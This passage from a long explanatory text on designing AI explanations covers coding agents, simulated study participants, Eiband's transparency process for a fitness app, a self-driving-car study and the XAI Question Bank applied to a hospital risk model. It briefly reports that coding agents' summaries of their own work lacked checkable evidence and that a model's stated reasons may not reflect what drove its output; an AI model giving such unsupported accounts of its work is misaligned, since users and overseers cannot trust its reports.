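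A designer could have predicted many of the other questions. Most of the programmers' categories were already in the Question Bank, and questions about accuracy and training data would occur to almost anyone. Sun and colleagues did not ask a designer to list Alex's questions beforehand, so how much the workshops added is a matter of judgement. The researchers also influenced the results by choosing the code. They warn that the choice of example can sway a discussion, and recommend examples that include the system's errors. A flawless translation would probably have produced fewer questions about what the model gets wrong.

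### When the tool acts as well as writes

Alex's system offered code, and he decided what to do with it. By 2025, programmers were using agents, which can search and edit multiple files, run commands and test the result. Users of these tools need explanations that Alex did not, although some recent findings match those from the workshops.

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) counts what developers asked an AI agent during real tasks. In half of their prompts, developers asked the agent to change code. In another 27 per cent they asked it to explain the existing code, and in 11 per cent they asked about changes it had made. Requests to explain existing code do not count as explanation needs here, because they concern the developer's own project and not the AI system. Questions about the agent were therefore a fairly small share. But the agent usually summarised its changes at the end, so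 the figure may leave out needs that the summary had already met.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who questioned whether the agents' summaries of their own work were reliable. The summaries often described actions without evidence that anyone could check. The logs recorded failed commands but didn't connect them to the plan that had led to them. A user whose agent reports that all tests pass needs to know which tests ran and what they returned. Alex didn't need such proof of what the tool had done because he could read the code in front of him.

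The full record alone does not meet this need. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) turned raw records of failed runs into structured explanations and tested them with people. The structured explanations did better than both the raw records and explanations from a general-purpose language model.

Users also have to approve actions before they happen. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without checking it closely. The study suggests that agents should show what an action will change and make mistakes recoverable. A tool that only proposes text changes nothing until somebody accepts it, so the need to know what a command will change, and whether one can undo it, is new. The survey did not test whether such information would make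 people more careful, and those who approve without looking might ignore it too.

People who give an agent a long task and turn to other work also need to know when it has finished and how much checking remains. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) compared a code-completion assistant with an agent called OpenHands. Based on participants' feedback, it recommends that agents explain their actions and be better calibrated about whether they have done what the user asked.

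Other findings resemble earlier ones. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), a participant complained that an agent did not say why it had chosen one option when there were several. Others could see which cells had changed but not the calculation behind the new values. These are "why" questions, and participants in the 2022 workshops had already asked to see the alternatives. The developers in *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) expected an agent to notice when it lacked information and ask for it, much as the participants standing in for Alex had wanted the system to resolve its uncertainty with them. Failing to ask can do more harm with an agent, however, because a misunderstanding may spread through many files before anyone notices. The developers in the 2026 survey intervened mostly to correct a misunderstood task.

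The right time to explain is also less obvious when an agent works for a long time. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) studied agents that operate a computer through its ordinary screens, and found that participants valued the agent's reasoning most after the run. Several participants, who were developers, wanted to see the whole plan themselves but thought end users would want only the names of the actions. This is good evidence of what those developers want, but their view of end users is a guess, and developers have often been wrong about what end users want.

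Chat assistants let researchers observe users' questions directly, but the design of the chat affects what people ask. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 61 people used an assistant that explained a model for judging loan applications. They sent 1,946 messages, about 40 per cent of them based on five questions that the researchers had supplied as hints. Some people also asked the assistant for its own opinion of an application. They could have needed a second opinion, or they could equally have wanted to avoid working through the explanations.

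An alternative is to question people while they do a task. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gave people factual questions to answer with ChatGPT, had them think aloud, and asked what would make them more confident in each answer. With this method, people don't have to imagine Alex, and they focus on the single claim they are about to rely on, whereas the programmers in 2022 asked about the origin of the training data as a whole.

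### Simulated participants

Workshops and interviews take time, while a language model can simulate 50 fraud reviewers in a morning. Researchers have tested such simulated users mainly on website usability and study wording, which are easier problems than finding out what people need explained.

*UXAgent* (2025) sent 60 simulated users through a real shopping website and gave the results to five user-experience researchers. The researchers found the behaviour "not like real humans", partly because it was so detailed, but still thought the data helpful for improving a study. They did not compare the simulated users' problems with those of real shoppers. *Bridging HCI and AI Research for the Evaluation of Conversational SE Assistants* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a simulated user gave a substantial amount of usability feedback that human users had not given, and was useful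 for finding unusual cases. A model asked for unusual situations might well suggest the overnight visitor missing from a home-monitoring scenario. It could also suggest problems that nobody has, so a team would still need to ask people which problems are real.

*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants for a more limited purpose. A researcher describes a population, and a model creates 50 people within it, writing a biography for each without any information about the study. The researcher then reads their reasoning to check whether they understood a question as intended, before real participants answer it. A team could test the question about Alex this way to find out whether it is ambiguous, but would still base its findings on real participants' answers.

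The same paper mentions hyper-accuracy, a distortion in earlier simulations in which simulated people answer factual questions more correctly than real ones do. This would be a serious fault in a study of explanation needs, because those needs often come from mistakes, like the hospital patient's false belief about her doctor's notes. A model simulating the patient has to generate the mistake, and is likely to produce one that people have already written about. More capable models may simulate ignorance better, but they still wouldn't have information about what this particular group of patients believes.

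*Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025), a review of how researchers in human-computer interaction use language models, adds the objection that simulating people deprives them of the chance to consent to the research, a problem that better models would not remove. The loss is larger in participatory design, where real nurses or customers have a right to a say in the system that a simulation cannot exercise for them. The review also recommends that researchers consider whether checking a simulation properly would take more effort than the simulation saves.

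Language models can help write explanation requirements while the needs come from users. *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (2025) started from reviews in which users said that something had confused them. ChatGPT 3.5, a very old model by 2026, turned each selected review into a requirement and an explanation. At first it copied over emotional or irrelevant remarks, so the researchers gave it summaries of the reviews instead, and one of them checked all 58 by hand. The method misses users who never write reviews, but it bases each requirement on confusion that a user reported.

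## Eiband's five-stage process in a commercial fitness app

*Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* (Eiband, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) proposes a five-stage process that builds on what users already believe about how a product on the market works. The design team compares these beliefs with what the company's staff know about the system, and users then choose which of the differences they want explained. The test case was a fitness app from Freeletics, a Munich company that employed one of the six authors. The other five were at LMU Munich.

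The app's digital coach gives each user a personal training plan. According to Eiband's doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Users in Understanding Intelligent Everyday Systems* (2019), the plan is based on the user's profile and past performance, other users' data, and a fitness level that the system infers. Users see the plan but not how it came about. They can't easily judge it by its results either, because goals such as building muscle or losing weight are vague and hard to break down into steps.

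### Why companies had not explained their products

By 2018, researchers had been calling for more transparent systems for about 30 years, with little effect on commercial products. The main exception was the label that many recommender systems attach to their suggestions. Eiband and colleagues offer four possible reasons. Some published guidelines were too abstract to apply to a complicated product. Some were also impractical for a real product, for example because explanations would take up much of the screen. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had worked out how to add explanations to an existing interface. Finally, companies might be using algorithms, such as neural networks, that can be only partly explained.

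The researchers suggested these reasons but did not survey companies to test them. A better design process could help with the first three but can't do much about the fourth, which matters much more for products built on language models than it did for a fitness coach in 2018. The list also omits a simpler reason, that a company may want to keep its algorithm secret, though Eiband and colleagues mention this elsewhere as one of several interests the process has to reconcile. A company may want to satisfy new data protection law without giving away its intellectual property. Users may want to understand the coach without reading much, and designers have to work within a small screen, a house style and a fixed sequence of steps.

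### From what staff know to what users should know

A "transparency team" is responsible for adding explanations to the product. It works with other employees at some stages of the process and with users at others. The team describes the algorithm in terms of key components, which can be inputs, outputs, relations between the two, or steps in the calculation.

| Stage | Guiding questions | Who joins the team | Suggested methods | Output |
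|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert mental model | What happens in the system, as far as we know? What can we explain? | Employees | Workshops, interviews | A common language and a list of key components |
| User mental model | How do users make sense of the system now? Where do they differ from the experts? | Users | Surveys, interviews, hypothetical scenarios, drawing, problem-solving tasks | A composite of users' beliefs, with the differences recorded |
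| Target mental model | Which key components do users want to see? How interested are they in the algorithm at all? | Users | In-depth interviews, focus groups, hypothetical scenarios, card sorting | The content to explain |
| Iterative prototyping | How can the interface bring users to the target? Where do explanations fit? | Employees | Workshops, brainstorming, design guidelines, rough and polished prototypes | A new interface |
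| Evaluation | How have users' mental models changed? Have they reached the target? | Users | Interviews, thinking aloud, questionnaires, hypothetical scenarios, problem-solving tasks | A decision to finish or to revise the prototype |

Needs specification takes up the first three stages, and presentation the last two. (Eiband's dissertation gives the number of stages as seven but lists these five, perhaps because the count includes the two phases.)

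The expert mental model is that of a hypothetical user, not an engineer. It contains every key component, and is roughly what a user would believe after learning everything the company could explain. The team has to simplify the algorithm to write it, and may leave out details the company wants to protect. The workshops also get designers and engineers to use the same words for the same parts of the system.

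The team then finds out how users of the current interface think the system works. It combines their accounts into a single user mental model and records every point where it differs from the experts' model.

The target mental model is the picture of the system that the finished design should give its users. In Eiband's description, users look at the differences between the two models and select the information they find most relevant, interesting and helpful, at the level of detail they prefer. The team adds this selection to the existing user mental model. One way to run the session is card sorting, in which each card describes one component and participants arrange the cards by how much they want to know about each component.

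This step partly solves the problem that Miyake and Norman described, that people need some knowledge of a subject before they can ask about it. A user who has never imagined that other people's results affect her training plan won't ask how they do. But if she reads on a card that they do, she can say whether she wants to know more. The team also has to ask how interested users are in the algorithm, so it may find that they want very little explained.

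In the last two stages, the team designs an interface around the target, then elicits users' mental models again and compares them with the target. If they don't match, Eiband instructs the team to return to prototyping. This loop changes only how the content is presented. Users might understand everything in the target and still make poor decisions because it contained the wrong things, and the instructions include no step for going back to choose different content. A team can still do so, and probably should whenever an evaluation reveals a question that nobody had put on a card.

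### What the team did at Freeletics

The transparency team used workshops with Freeletics employees to learn how the coach worked, so it could compare a user's belief about the coach with a description from the people who ran it. Few researchers get this kind of access. Eiband also studied problems that people reported with Facebook, Netflix and two Google products, but did so from outside the companies and could not check whether a reported problem came from the algorithm.

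The researchers used interviews, the critical incident technique and a drawing task to find out what users believed. In the critical incident technique, people describe a particular event that mattered to them, good or bad, instead of giving their general opinion. In the drawing task, they sketch how they think the system works. Eiband had used the same techniques with less success in an earlier study of personalisation and privacy in Germany and India. Many participants in that study did not use words such as "personalisation" and "algorithm", so abstract questions were of limited use. This was less of a problem at Freeletics because the questions concerned one particular app.

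The drawings revealed misconceptions about the system, and drawing seems well suited to finding them. If a user says "it adapts to me", an interviewer can't tell whether she understands the system correctly. If she has to draw what happens between finishing one workout and receiving the next, she has to show how she thinks it adapts, even if she is guessing.

The team designed text and animations for the app that explained the suggested training plan, the data behind it, and how those data had affected it. These included an explanation of the user's performance level. Eiband describes the purpose of the explanations as utilitarian, meaning they were supposed to help people train more efficiently and avoid injuries. The team left out information that served neither goal. Users could read or watch the explanations but could not use them to correct the coach.

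This choice of purpose shaped which explanations were considered before users selected any. Suppose a user wonders what else the company does with her age and weight. She needs an explanation because she may be deciding whether to keep her account, but the answer would not make her a better athlete. A team with a utilitarian purpose would probably leave that explanation out, and might never offer it to users as an option.

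Eiband reports 40 participants for the whole project, so any single stage probably involved fewer. Her summary describes the explanations but gives no score for how closely users' mental models finally matched the target. The researchers also developed and tried out the process in the same project. The project shows that a company and its users can work through these stages on a real product. To show that the stages uncover needs that a few ordinary interviews would miss, someone would have to run both on the same app and compare the results.

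### A target with a mistake in it

The rule for building the target is easier to understand with sets. The example here uses an invented coach, not the Freeletics coach. Let E be the set of components in the expert mental model, and U the set of things that users believe. The gap, E − U, contains everything in E that is not in U. Users select part of this gap, called S. The target T is U ∪ S, which contains everything in U or S.

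| | Statement about the coach | In E | In U | In S | In T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It uses your age and gender | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | It uses your past workout times | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | It uses the rating you give after each workout | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | It calculates a performance level for you | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | It compares you with similar users | Yes | No | No | No |
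| 6 | If you skip a rating, it assumes the workout was easy and makes the next one harder | Yes | No | No | No |
| 7 | A human trainer checks every plan | No | Yes | No | Yes |

So E is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and U is {1, 2, 7}. The gap is {3, 4, 5, 6}, from which users select S = {3, 4}. The target is {1, 2, 3, 4, 7}.

Statement 7 is false, and it is in the target. Real users may well hold such a belief. Freeletics says on its website that its Coach "isn't a real person", which suggests that some people think otherwise. The belief could also do harm. Someone with a sore knee might carry on with a plan because she assumes that a trainer would have stopped her.

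The selection session would not expose the mistake, because the cards come from the gap, which contains only things the coach does. "No human checks your plan" is not a component of the algorithm, so nobody would write a card for it. If the team then applied the rule literally, a user who still believed in the trainer would match the target perfectly in the evaluation, while a user who had found out the truth would fall one item short.

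Eiband and colleagues surely did not intend this. They have the team record every difference between the two models, including false beliefs. A companion paper, *Normative vs Pragmatic* (Eiband, Schneider and Buschek, 2018), recommends explanations that address the incorrect or incomplete parts of users' mental models. But the rule adds a selection to what users already believe and has no step for removing anything. *How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* (2022), a literature review with an interview study, instead defines the target as a combination of the parts of both models that count as relevant and useful. A team could drop statement 7 on that basis, but it could also keep it, because a person who thinks a trainer is watching may train harder. The team would still need to check separately whether a belief is true.

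Deleting statement 7 from the target is not enough, because users who believe there is a trainer will go on believing it if the app never mentions trainers. In a later study by Eiband, people who explored a flight-booking system to work out its rules tended to fit what they saw to their existing beliefs instead of revising them. The team therefore also has to add a correction where users will see it, such as a statement beside each new plan that no person has checked it.

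Statement 6 has the opposite problem, since it is true and important but not in the target. Users picked the workout rating and the performance level, which are about them and sound interesting. How the coach handles a missing rating sounds like a technicality, but it would matter to someone who skipped two ratings in a busy week and then strained a muscle in the third workout. People's interest in a component is a fair guide to whether they will read about it, but they can misjudge whether they need to know about it when it is described out of context.

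A team could address this by adding a set, R, of components that users must know about to avoid harm or a bad decision, whether or not users selected them. The revised target would be (U ∩ E) ∪ S ∪ R, plus a correction for each harmful false belief. U ∩ E keeps only the existing beliefs that are also in the expert model. In the example, the revised target is {1, 2, 3, 4, 6} plus the statement that no trainer checks the plan. Statement 5 can be left out because Eiband wants explanations to give users only what they need to reach their goal, so the target should be smaller than E.

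The drawback of R is that staff decide what goes into it, so users lose some of the say they had gained. The team can limit this by showing users consequences before asking them to choose. It could use a hypothetical scenario, one of the methods Eiband and colleagues list for this stage: "You come home late, forget the rating, and the next day's session is 20 per cent longer." Many users would probably select statement 6 after reading it.

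Some needs are outside both sets. The hospital manager in the readmission example needed an error rate for each ward. Teresa, the woman with motion sensors in her flat, needed to know who received reports about her nights. Neither fact is an input, an output or a step in a calculation, so a team that defines key components as Eiband and colleagues do could complete all five stages without discovering either need.

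### Explaining a self-driving car

*I Drive — You Trust* (Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues, 2019) used the process to decide what a self-driving car should show its passenger after doing something unexpected. A passenger in that situation has different questions from someone following a training plan, and less time to ask them. Heinrich Hussmann co-wrote both this paper and the one on Freeletics, so the reuse was not fully independent.

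The researchers first asked 20 people to compare presentation formats, including text, speech, statistics and camera images, and chose the one people preferred, a simplified picture of the car's surroundings. Next, they interviewed experts, who divided the car's work into perception, deliberation and action. The experts did not think ordinary users would want a deep understanding of the algorithm, and one called the planning of the car's exact path "too complex for normal users".

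Sixteen people then sat in a driving simulator and counted people in a video, to imitate a passenger with nothing to do. In one situation, the car slowed down in a forest because a deer was behind a tree. In the other, it stopped at a green light because it had received information that an emergency vehicle might cross the junction. After each situation, participants described what had happened. They then saw a picture with nine kinds of element, such as the planned route, recognised objects and the range of the sensors, and removed whatever they did not need in order to understand the situation. Finally, they described the situation again.

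This is a more concrete way to select content than sorting cards, because participants had just been puzzled by the car and could see whether the picture still made sense without a given element. The most important elements were the objects the car had detected and their predicted movements. Symbols showing which sensor had supplied the information were the least popular, possibly because people could not interpret them. Wiegand and colleagues still kept sensors in the target, because participants had often mentioned them when describing how such a car works.

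Some participants had beliefs that the experts did not share. One said that the car "is able to foresee dangers", and others expected it to explain its actions. The researchers excluded wrongly identified elements from the target, so they avoided the problem with statement 7. But excluding a false belief does not correct it. Of the nine elements, the sensor range came closest to correcting one, because it showed a passenger how far the car could sense.

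The researchers also departed from Eiband's process in how they chose the target mental model. They describe it as the users' mental model with components added from the experts' model, but in their final diagram they select it from components that appear in both. Read literally, this rule leaves out anything that only the experts knew about, which is where the researchers were supposed to look for things to explain.

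The "user mental model" is a composite of what different users describe. Wiegand and colleagues counted how many participants mentioned each element of a self-driving car. The most common element came up in 63 per cent of the descriptions and the rarest in 6 per cent, which is one person out of 16. A component can therefore belong to the users' model even though most users have never thought of it. The same problem affects Freeletics and any other product with more than one user. A team that crosses a component off the list because "users" already know it should check how many of them do.

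Participants understood the situations significantly better after seeing the explanations. The researchers graded each description by whether the person had noticed the relevant objects, understood how they were connected, and predicted what might happen next. But the explanation displayed the deer or emergency vehicle that the participant had missed, so the improvement mainly shows that people could read the picture. It does not show that they had a better mental model of the car, which would help them in new situations.

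*How Can We Develop Explainable Systems?* reports another small reuse of the process, by Tsai and Brusilovsky. They surveyed 14 people to build a user mental model for an explainable interface, and derived the target mental model from an experiment with 15. Other researchers have evidently found the stages useful for organising a project, but they have interpreted the target differently each time, so a team adopting the process should write down its own rule for what the target includes.

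### Measuring a mental model

The evaluation stage depends on finding out what users believe after they have seen the new interface. Eiband cites the design researcher Donald Norman's warning that one can't simply ask them. People may act on beliefs that differ from the ones they state, struggle to put some of what they know into words, or say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

Hein, Ullrich and colleagues (2025), in *What kind of technology transparency do users appreciate?*, compared what people felt they understood with what they actually understood. In an online experiment, 293 people imagined using two apps. With the weather app, they had to decide whether a friend's lemon tree could stay on the balcony overnight. The sleep app, linked to a ring, recommended getting up half an hour earlier. One group of 62 saw only the forecast and the recommendation. Another 119 also read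 a short text saying how far the real temperature might differ from the forecast, or which data the sleep recommendation was based on. The remaining 112 saw graphs meant to convey the same information.

The researchers measured understanding in two ways. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they had understood how the app worked. They also chose the most accurate of four descriptions of it, scoring 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one.

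| Comparison | Correct description | Feeling of having understood |
|---|---|---|
| Text against no explanation | Higher by 0.24 | No significant difference |
| Graph against no explanation | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Text against graph | Higher by 0.13 | Higher by 0.35 |

The text improved people's mental models, but they did not feel that they understood significantly more than people who had received no explanation. Most participants were already confident, rating their understanding at about 6 out of 7 on average. These ratings were only weakly correlated with the quality of their mental models (0.13). The Freeletics team would therefore have learned very little about users' actual understanding by asking them whether they now understood the coach. Trust is also a poor substitute, since even an explanation that contains no information can increase it.

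The comparison between text and graphs also matters for the prototyping stage. Hein and colleagues tried to keep the content the same in both formats, and still found that text worked better. A team can therefore choose the right target and still miss it because of the format. Hein and colleagues do not conclude that text is generally better, because their weather graph, which showed a band of possible temperatures, may have been hard to read. The sample was mostly students, with an average age of 24, and nobody used a working app or had a real lemon tree at risk.

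Choosing one description out of four is also a crude test of a mental model, because people can guess correctly or recognise an answer they could not have produced. A better question for the invented coach would be "You skip tonight's rating. What will tomorrow's workout be like?" Only someone who knows statement 6 can answer it reliably. Of the methods Eiband and colleagues suggest, problem-solving tasks like this one come closest to the decisions users will have to make.

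### When the staff cannot fully describe the system

The whole process depends on the expert mental model, so it assumes that somebody in the company knows how the system works. The guiding question for that stage allows for gaps, since it is about what happens "to the best of our knowledge". For a fitness coach, staff can at least name the inputs. Freeletics now lists age, gender, fitness level and feedback on training sessions, among other factors. Staff may find it harder to say how much each input matters if the system has learned this from data.

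The gap is wider with a language model. Suppose a company's coaching app sends a user's profile, last ten workouts and latest message to a language model, which replies with a plan. Staff can say exactly what data and instructions the app sends, and whether another program checks the plan for dangerous exercises. All of that belongs in E, and users may care about much of it. But staff can't explain in the same way why the model chose lunges over squats, particularly if another company trained it.

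They can find out some of this by experiment. If they request a hundred plans for a 40-year-old and a hundred for a 65-year-old with an otherwise identical profile, they can see whether age makes the plans easier and by how much. This relation between an input and an output is a key component by Eiband's definition, so the first stage would need testing as well as workshops for such products.

Asking the model why it chose the lunges can't replace testing. It will usually produce a plausible reason, but that reason is also generated text and may not be what affected the plan. Experienced users of coding agents, interviewed for *From Watching to Steering*, had similar doubts about the agents' summaries of their own work. A team can check a stated reason by changing the input. If the reason given for avoiding squats is the user's knee injury, the team can remove the injury from the profile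 and request the plan again several times. If squats are still missing from nearly all the plans, the explanation is doubtful and should not go into the expert mental model.

A recent process, described in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026), uses language models to write explanations. The researchers worked on a system that classifies online reviews as genuine or fake, and interviewed ten people about how they recognise a fake review. The interviewees looked for details of personal experience, a coherent story and believable emotions, and considered what the reviewer might be trying to achieve. The researchers put these cues into templates that instruct a language model to explain the system's classifications. They also set explicit goals for the explanations, such as simplicity or persuasiveness. Eiband's process has no separate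 step for setting such goals.

In an evaluation with 166 people, these explanations had several advantages over highlighting the words that most influenced the classifier, including being more understandable and satisfying. This is unsurprising, because genuine and fake reviews use much the same vocabulary, and a shopper learns very little from a few highlighted words.

Such an explanation risks describing U as if it were E. The classifier may have rejected a review because of a statistical pattern in its wording, while the language model's explanation cites a lack of personal detail because people care about that cue. A reader would then believe something false, and would have little reason to question it because it fits her own way of thinking. The participants' ratings of understandability, trust or persuasiveness could not reveal this. Naveed and colleagues argue that an explanation should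 help people make sense of a result and need not mirror the model's internal workings. That may be enough for a shopper choosing a kettle, but a customer whose honest review the platform has removed needs the actual reason to contest the decision.

Eiband's process also works best with a system that stays the same. She acknowledges that everyday systems change with their data, and says the Freeletics study treated the app as a "snapshot" with fixed behaviour so that the researchers could compare users' beliefs with it. A product built on a language model may give different answers to the same request, and its behaviour can shift when the supplier updates the model. Users may then hold a false belief because the company taught them something that was true a few months earlier.

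A team can prepare for model updates when it chooses the target mental model. The company decides which data the program sends to the AI model and whether a person checks the plan, so it can keep explanations of these up to date. Claims about how the AI model weighs age against past workouts are more likely to go out of date. If users select one, the team will have to repeat its tests after every update and change the explanation when the results change.

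## Clinicians' questions as the basis for explaining a hospital risk model

Eiband's process describes users' information needs by component, such as the performance level that a fitness coach calculates. But one user may want to know why her level fell and another may want to know how to raise his, and a single explanation of the level may not help both. Designers can separate these needs by writing each one as a question.

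Brian Lim and Anind Dey used scenarios to collect many people's questions about context-aware applications, which are programs that respond to their surroundings, such as a phone that silences itself in meetings. They sorted the questions into what they called intelligibility types, each of which is a kind of information that helps somebody understand the program. For the phone, "Why did it silence that call?" and "What would it do if I left the room?" belong to different types. Other types cover a program's inputs and outputs, how it works in general, why it did not do something else, how certain its outputs are and how to control it.

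Liao, Gruen and Miller adapted some of these types to machine learning in the XAI Question Bank. They started with the kinds of explanation that existing algorithms could produce and worked out which user questions each kind could answer. These included Lim and Dey's how, why, why-not and what-if questions, along with two others: what would have to change for a case to get a different prediction, and how much could change without affecting the prediction. They then added questions about training data, output and performance, which teams answer mainly with documentation and test results.

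This gave the bank its nine main categories. The examples below are about the readmission program that estimated a 78-year-old woman's risk at 64 per cent.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| How | How does the program estimate risk across all patients? |
| Why | Why did it give her 64 per cent? |
| Why not | Why isn't she low-risk, when she looks so well? |
| How to be that | What would have to change for her to become low-risk? |
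| How to still be this | How much could her blood pressure change without altering her risk? |
| What if | What would her score be with only one admission in the past year? |
| Performance | How often is the program wrong about surgical patients? |
| Data | Which hospitals' patients did it learn from? |
| Output | What does 64 per cent mean, and what should a doctor do with it? |

"Why not" and "How to be that" are easy to confuse, but Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, separate them by the user's purpose. A doctor who is surprised by a patient's score asks "Why not" and wants to compare her with patients who scored low. A doctor who wants to lower the score asks "How to be that" and needs the smallest change that would do it, or one the patient can make.

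### What designers remembered users asking

Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, who mostly worked on products for analysing data or supporting decisions. Each practitioner chose a product and listed as many of its users' questions as they could. The researchers then showed them cards with the first version of the question bank. This order made it easier to find questions that the bank lacked, although some of the 170 questions came up later in the conversation.

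Of these questions, 124 fitted one of the nine categories and 46 did not. The researchers discarded 22 of the 46, such as a request for the summary of an article, because they made sense only for a particular product. They grouped the other 24 into five new forms of question under the heading "Others", covering matters such as how the system will change, why it uses a certain input, what a technical term means and how other people have fared with the system. They also filled gaps in the existing categories. The data category, for instance, had a question about the source of the training data but none about the number of cases.

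The first version covered 124 of the 148 questions that remained after 22 were discarded, or 84 per cent. This measure is generous, because a question counted as covered if it fitted a broad category such as "output", even when the bank contained nothing similar.

The interviews pointed to five factors that affect what users ask. The first is their reason for wanting an explanation. A supply-chain manager who learns that a delivery will be late wants to know the cause, because a phone call may fix some delays but not one due to the weather. The second is when they ask. People tend to ask about training data when they first get a system, and to ask why after a surprising result. The third is the decision itself, including how urgent, complex and serious it is. Doctors who would accept many false alarms to avoid missing one tumour need to know which kind of mistake a system tends to make. The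 fourth is the type of algorithm or data, and the fifth is the users' own responsibilities, attitude to AI, and knowledge of AI and of their field.

Liao, Gruen and Miller did not work out how much each of the five factors changes the questions, so a designer can't use the factors to predict what a particular group will ask, and somebody has to ask the group directly.

### Fifty-four questions from nine clinicians

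In 2021, Liao and colleagues published a four-step process for designing AI explanations around users' questions. Designers collect questions from users, then sort them and choose priorities. Next, designers and AI engineers match the priorities to technical solutions. Finally, they design the screens, evaluate them and revise them, preferably with users. The researchers developed the process in workshops with 11 designers, data scientists and explainable AI researchers, and revised it after comments from ten more practitioners.

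They tried all four steps on a program that a technology company was developing with a large hospital in 2020. The program predicted each patient's risk of an adverse event, such as an unplanned hospital stay, so that staff could plan care for the patients most at risk. The model was a neural network trained mainly on Medicare insurance claims. Nine doctors and research nurses took part in the user research, five from the hospital and four from the company.

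The interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. In the first half, clinicians described how they assessed a patient's risk and what they did to prevent emergencies. The interviewers then asked how an AI system might help, and most participants imagined something close to the planned product, which would flag high-risk patients and help to choose a treatment. After that, the interviewers asked what the clinicians would want to understand about such a system, what it should answer when they looked at one patient's risk, and what else they would need to know to feel comfortable using it. For each question a clinician raised, the interviewers also asked why the clinician wanted to know and what a good answer would look like.

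The clinicians asked 54 questions in total, between three and 12 each. In the second step, two of the researchers and the designers sorted these into categories using the question bank. This took some interpretation because the clinicians' wording differed from the bank's. For example, one clinician asked whether the reason for a risk was "something in his medical history, social environment, fitness level", which they classified as a "Why" question. The team prioritized the four most common categories.

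| Category | Clinicians who asked | What they wanted to know | What the team put on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 9 of 9 | Which risk factors lay behind a prediction | A chart ranking the patient's features by how much they raised or lowered the risk |
| How to be that | 6 of 9 | What they could do to lower the risk | A list of risk factors to eliminate |
| Data | 5 of 9 | Whether the program had learned from patients like theirs | A pop-up panel with the source and size of the data, patient demographics and missing kinds of data |
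| Performance | 4 of 9 | For which patients the program worked less well | The model's confidence in each prediction, in words and as an error bar |

Six clinicians asked how to lower the risk, but the IBM designers had recalled only three questions of this general kind among 170. The designers may not have noticed such questions, or clinicians may ask more of them because their job is to intervene. Either way, a team that relied on the designers' memories would probably have given this category a low priority.

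The team separately analysed the reasons clinicians gave for their questions and turned them into five requirements. The explanations should help clinicians learn something non-obvious about the patient, choose a practical next step, decide whether the patient needed more of their time, judge whether a particular prediction was reliable, and feel more confident about using the system. Two people could ask the same "Why" question for different reasons, so a correct answer might still not help one of them. The team could check the finished screen against these requirements.

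### The guide from questions to algorithms

For the third step, Liao and colleagues provide a guide that maps each category of question to the kinds of explanation that could answer it and some algorithms that produce them. The table below is a shortened version that includes additions by Liao and Varshney.

| Question | What to show | Some suggested algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| How | The most important features overall, or a set of rules or a decision tree that approximates the model | Global feature importance, tree surrogates |
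| Why | The features that contributed most to this prediction, a rule the case meets, or similar cases with the same prediction | LIME, SHAP, Anchors, ProtoDash |
| Why not | What led to this prediction and what would have led to the other, or typical cases with the other outcome | Contrastive Explanation Method, ProtoDash |
| How to be that | The smallest changes that would alter the prediction, or very similar cases with a different outcome | Contrastive Explanation Method, DiCE |
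| How to still be this | The range of values, or the rule, that keeps the prediction the same | Contrastive Explanation Method, Anchors |
| What if | How the prediction changes as a chosen input changes | Partial dependence plots |

For data, output and performance, the guide points to standard documents that describe a dataset or a model, along with accuracy measures and estimates of uncertainty.

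A designer can use the middle column without knowing how the algorithms work, while an engineer needs the last one. LIME, for example, makes many slightly altered copies of a patient's record, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in the formula show which features mattered most for records like that patient's. A designer only needs to know that LIME produces a ranked list of reasons for one prediction, with no recommended change.

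The guide can also draw a team's attention to less familiar options. One data scientist who commented on the process said that in XAI, what "everyone talks about is LIME and SHAP". The hospital project team chose a feature-importance chart for the "Why" questions, but calculated it with code from an earlier project instead of LIME or SHAP. The guide allows for such decisions, many of which depend on what a team already has.

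### One question from the interview to the screen

One participant, P1, came from the company and had a lot of experience with AI systems. One of her 12 questions was whether she could make "some kind of adjustment or accommodation" to a patient's care. She asked this because medical guidelines are for a broad population, and she wanted to know what would work for patients like hers.

Liao and colleagues classified this as a "How to be that" question, with lower risk as the "that". The team picked the Contrastive Explanation Method from the mapping guide. This algorithm finds the features that would change the prediction most if they were higher, lower, absent or present, and calculates the effect of each. The team thought the size of the effect might also help a clinician decide whether to spend more time on a patient.

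The first design displayed the algorithm's output almost directly, as a list of features to change and the resulting drop in predicted risk. The team found that it did badly against the requirement for practical next steps. The list included a past visit to the emergency department, which nobody can change, and mood disorders, without advice on addressing them. The designers remembered another clinician, P4, saying that suggestions had to be reasonable and affordable, and that she couldn't start "calling everyone born in July".

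In response, the engineers restricted the algorithm to suggesting features that clinicians could change. Data scientists and designers then listed the features it suggested most often, and medical experts helped link them to outside guidance. In the revised design, "pneumonia risk" came with information about the vaccine and a link to order it, and "smoking" came with information about quitting and links to support programmes.

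The new version is clearly more useful, but it only partly answers P1. The program selects the risk factors from the patient's own record, but the linked advice is general, and she had found general guidelines insufficient. She had also asked what had been done for patients with the same risk profile who did well. The researchers put this question in the same category, although the algorithm's list of features does not contain that information. They classed her question about what had happened to similar patients who did badly as "How to still be this", which covers changes to the input that leave a prediction the same, although she was asking about real people.

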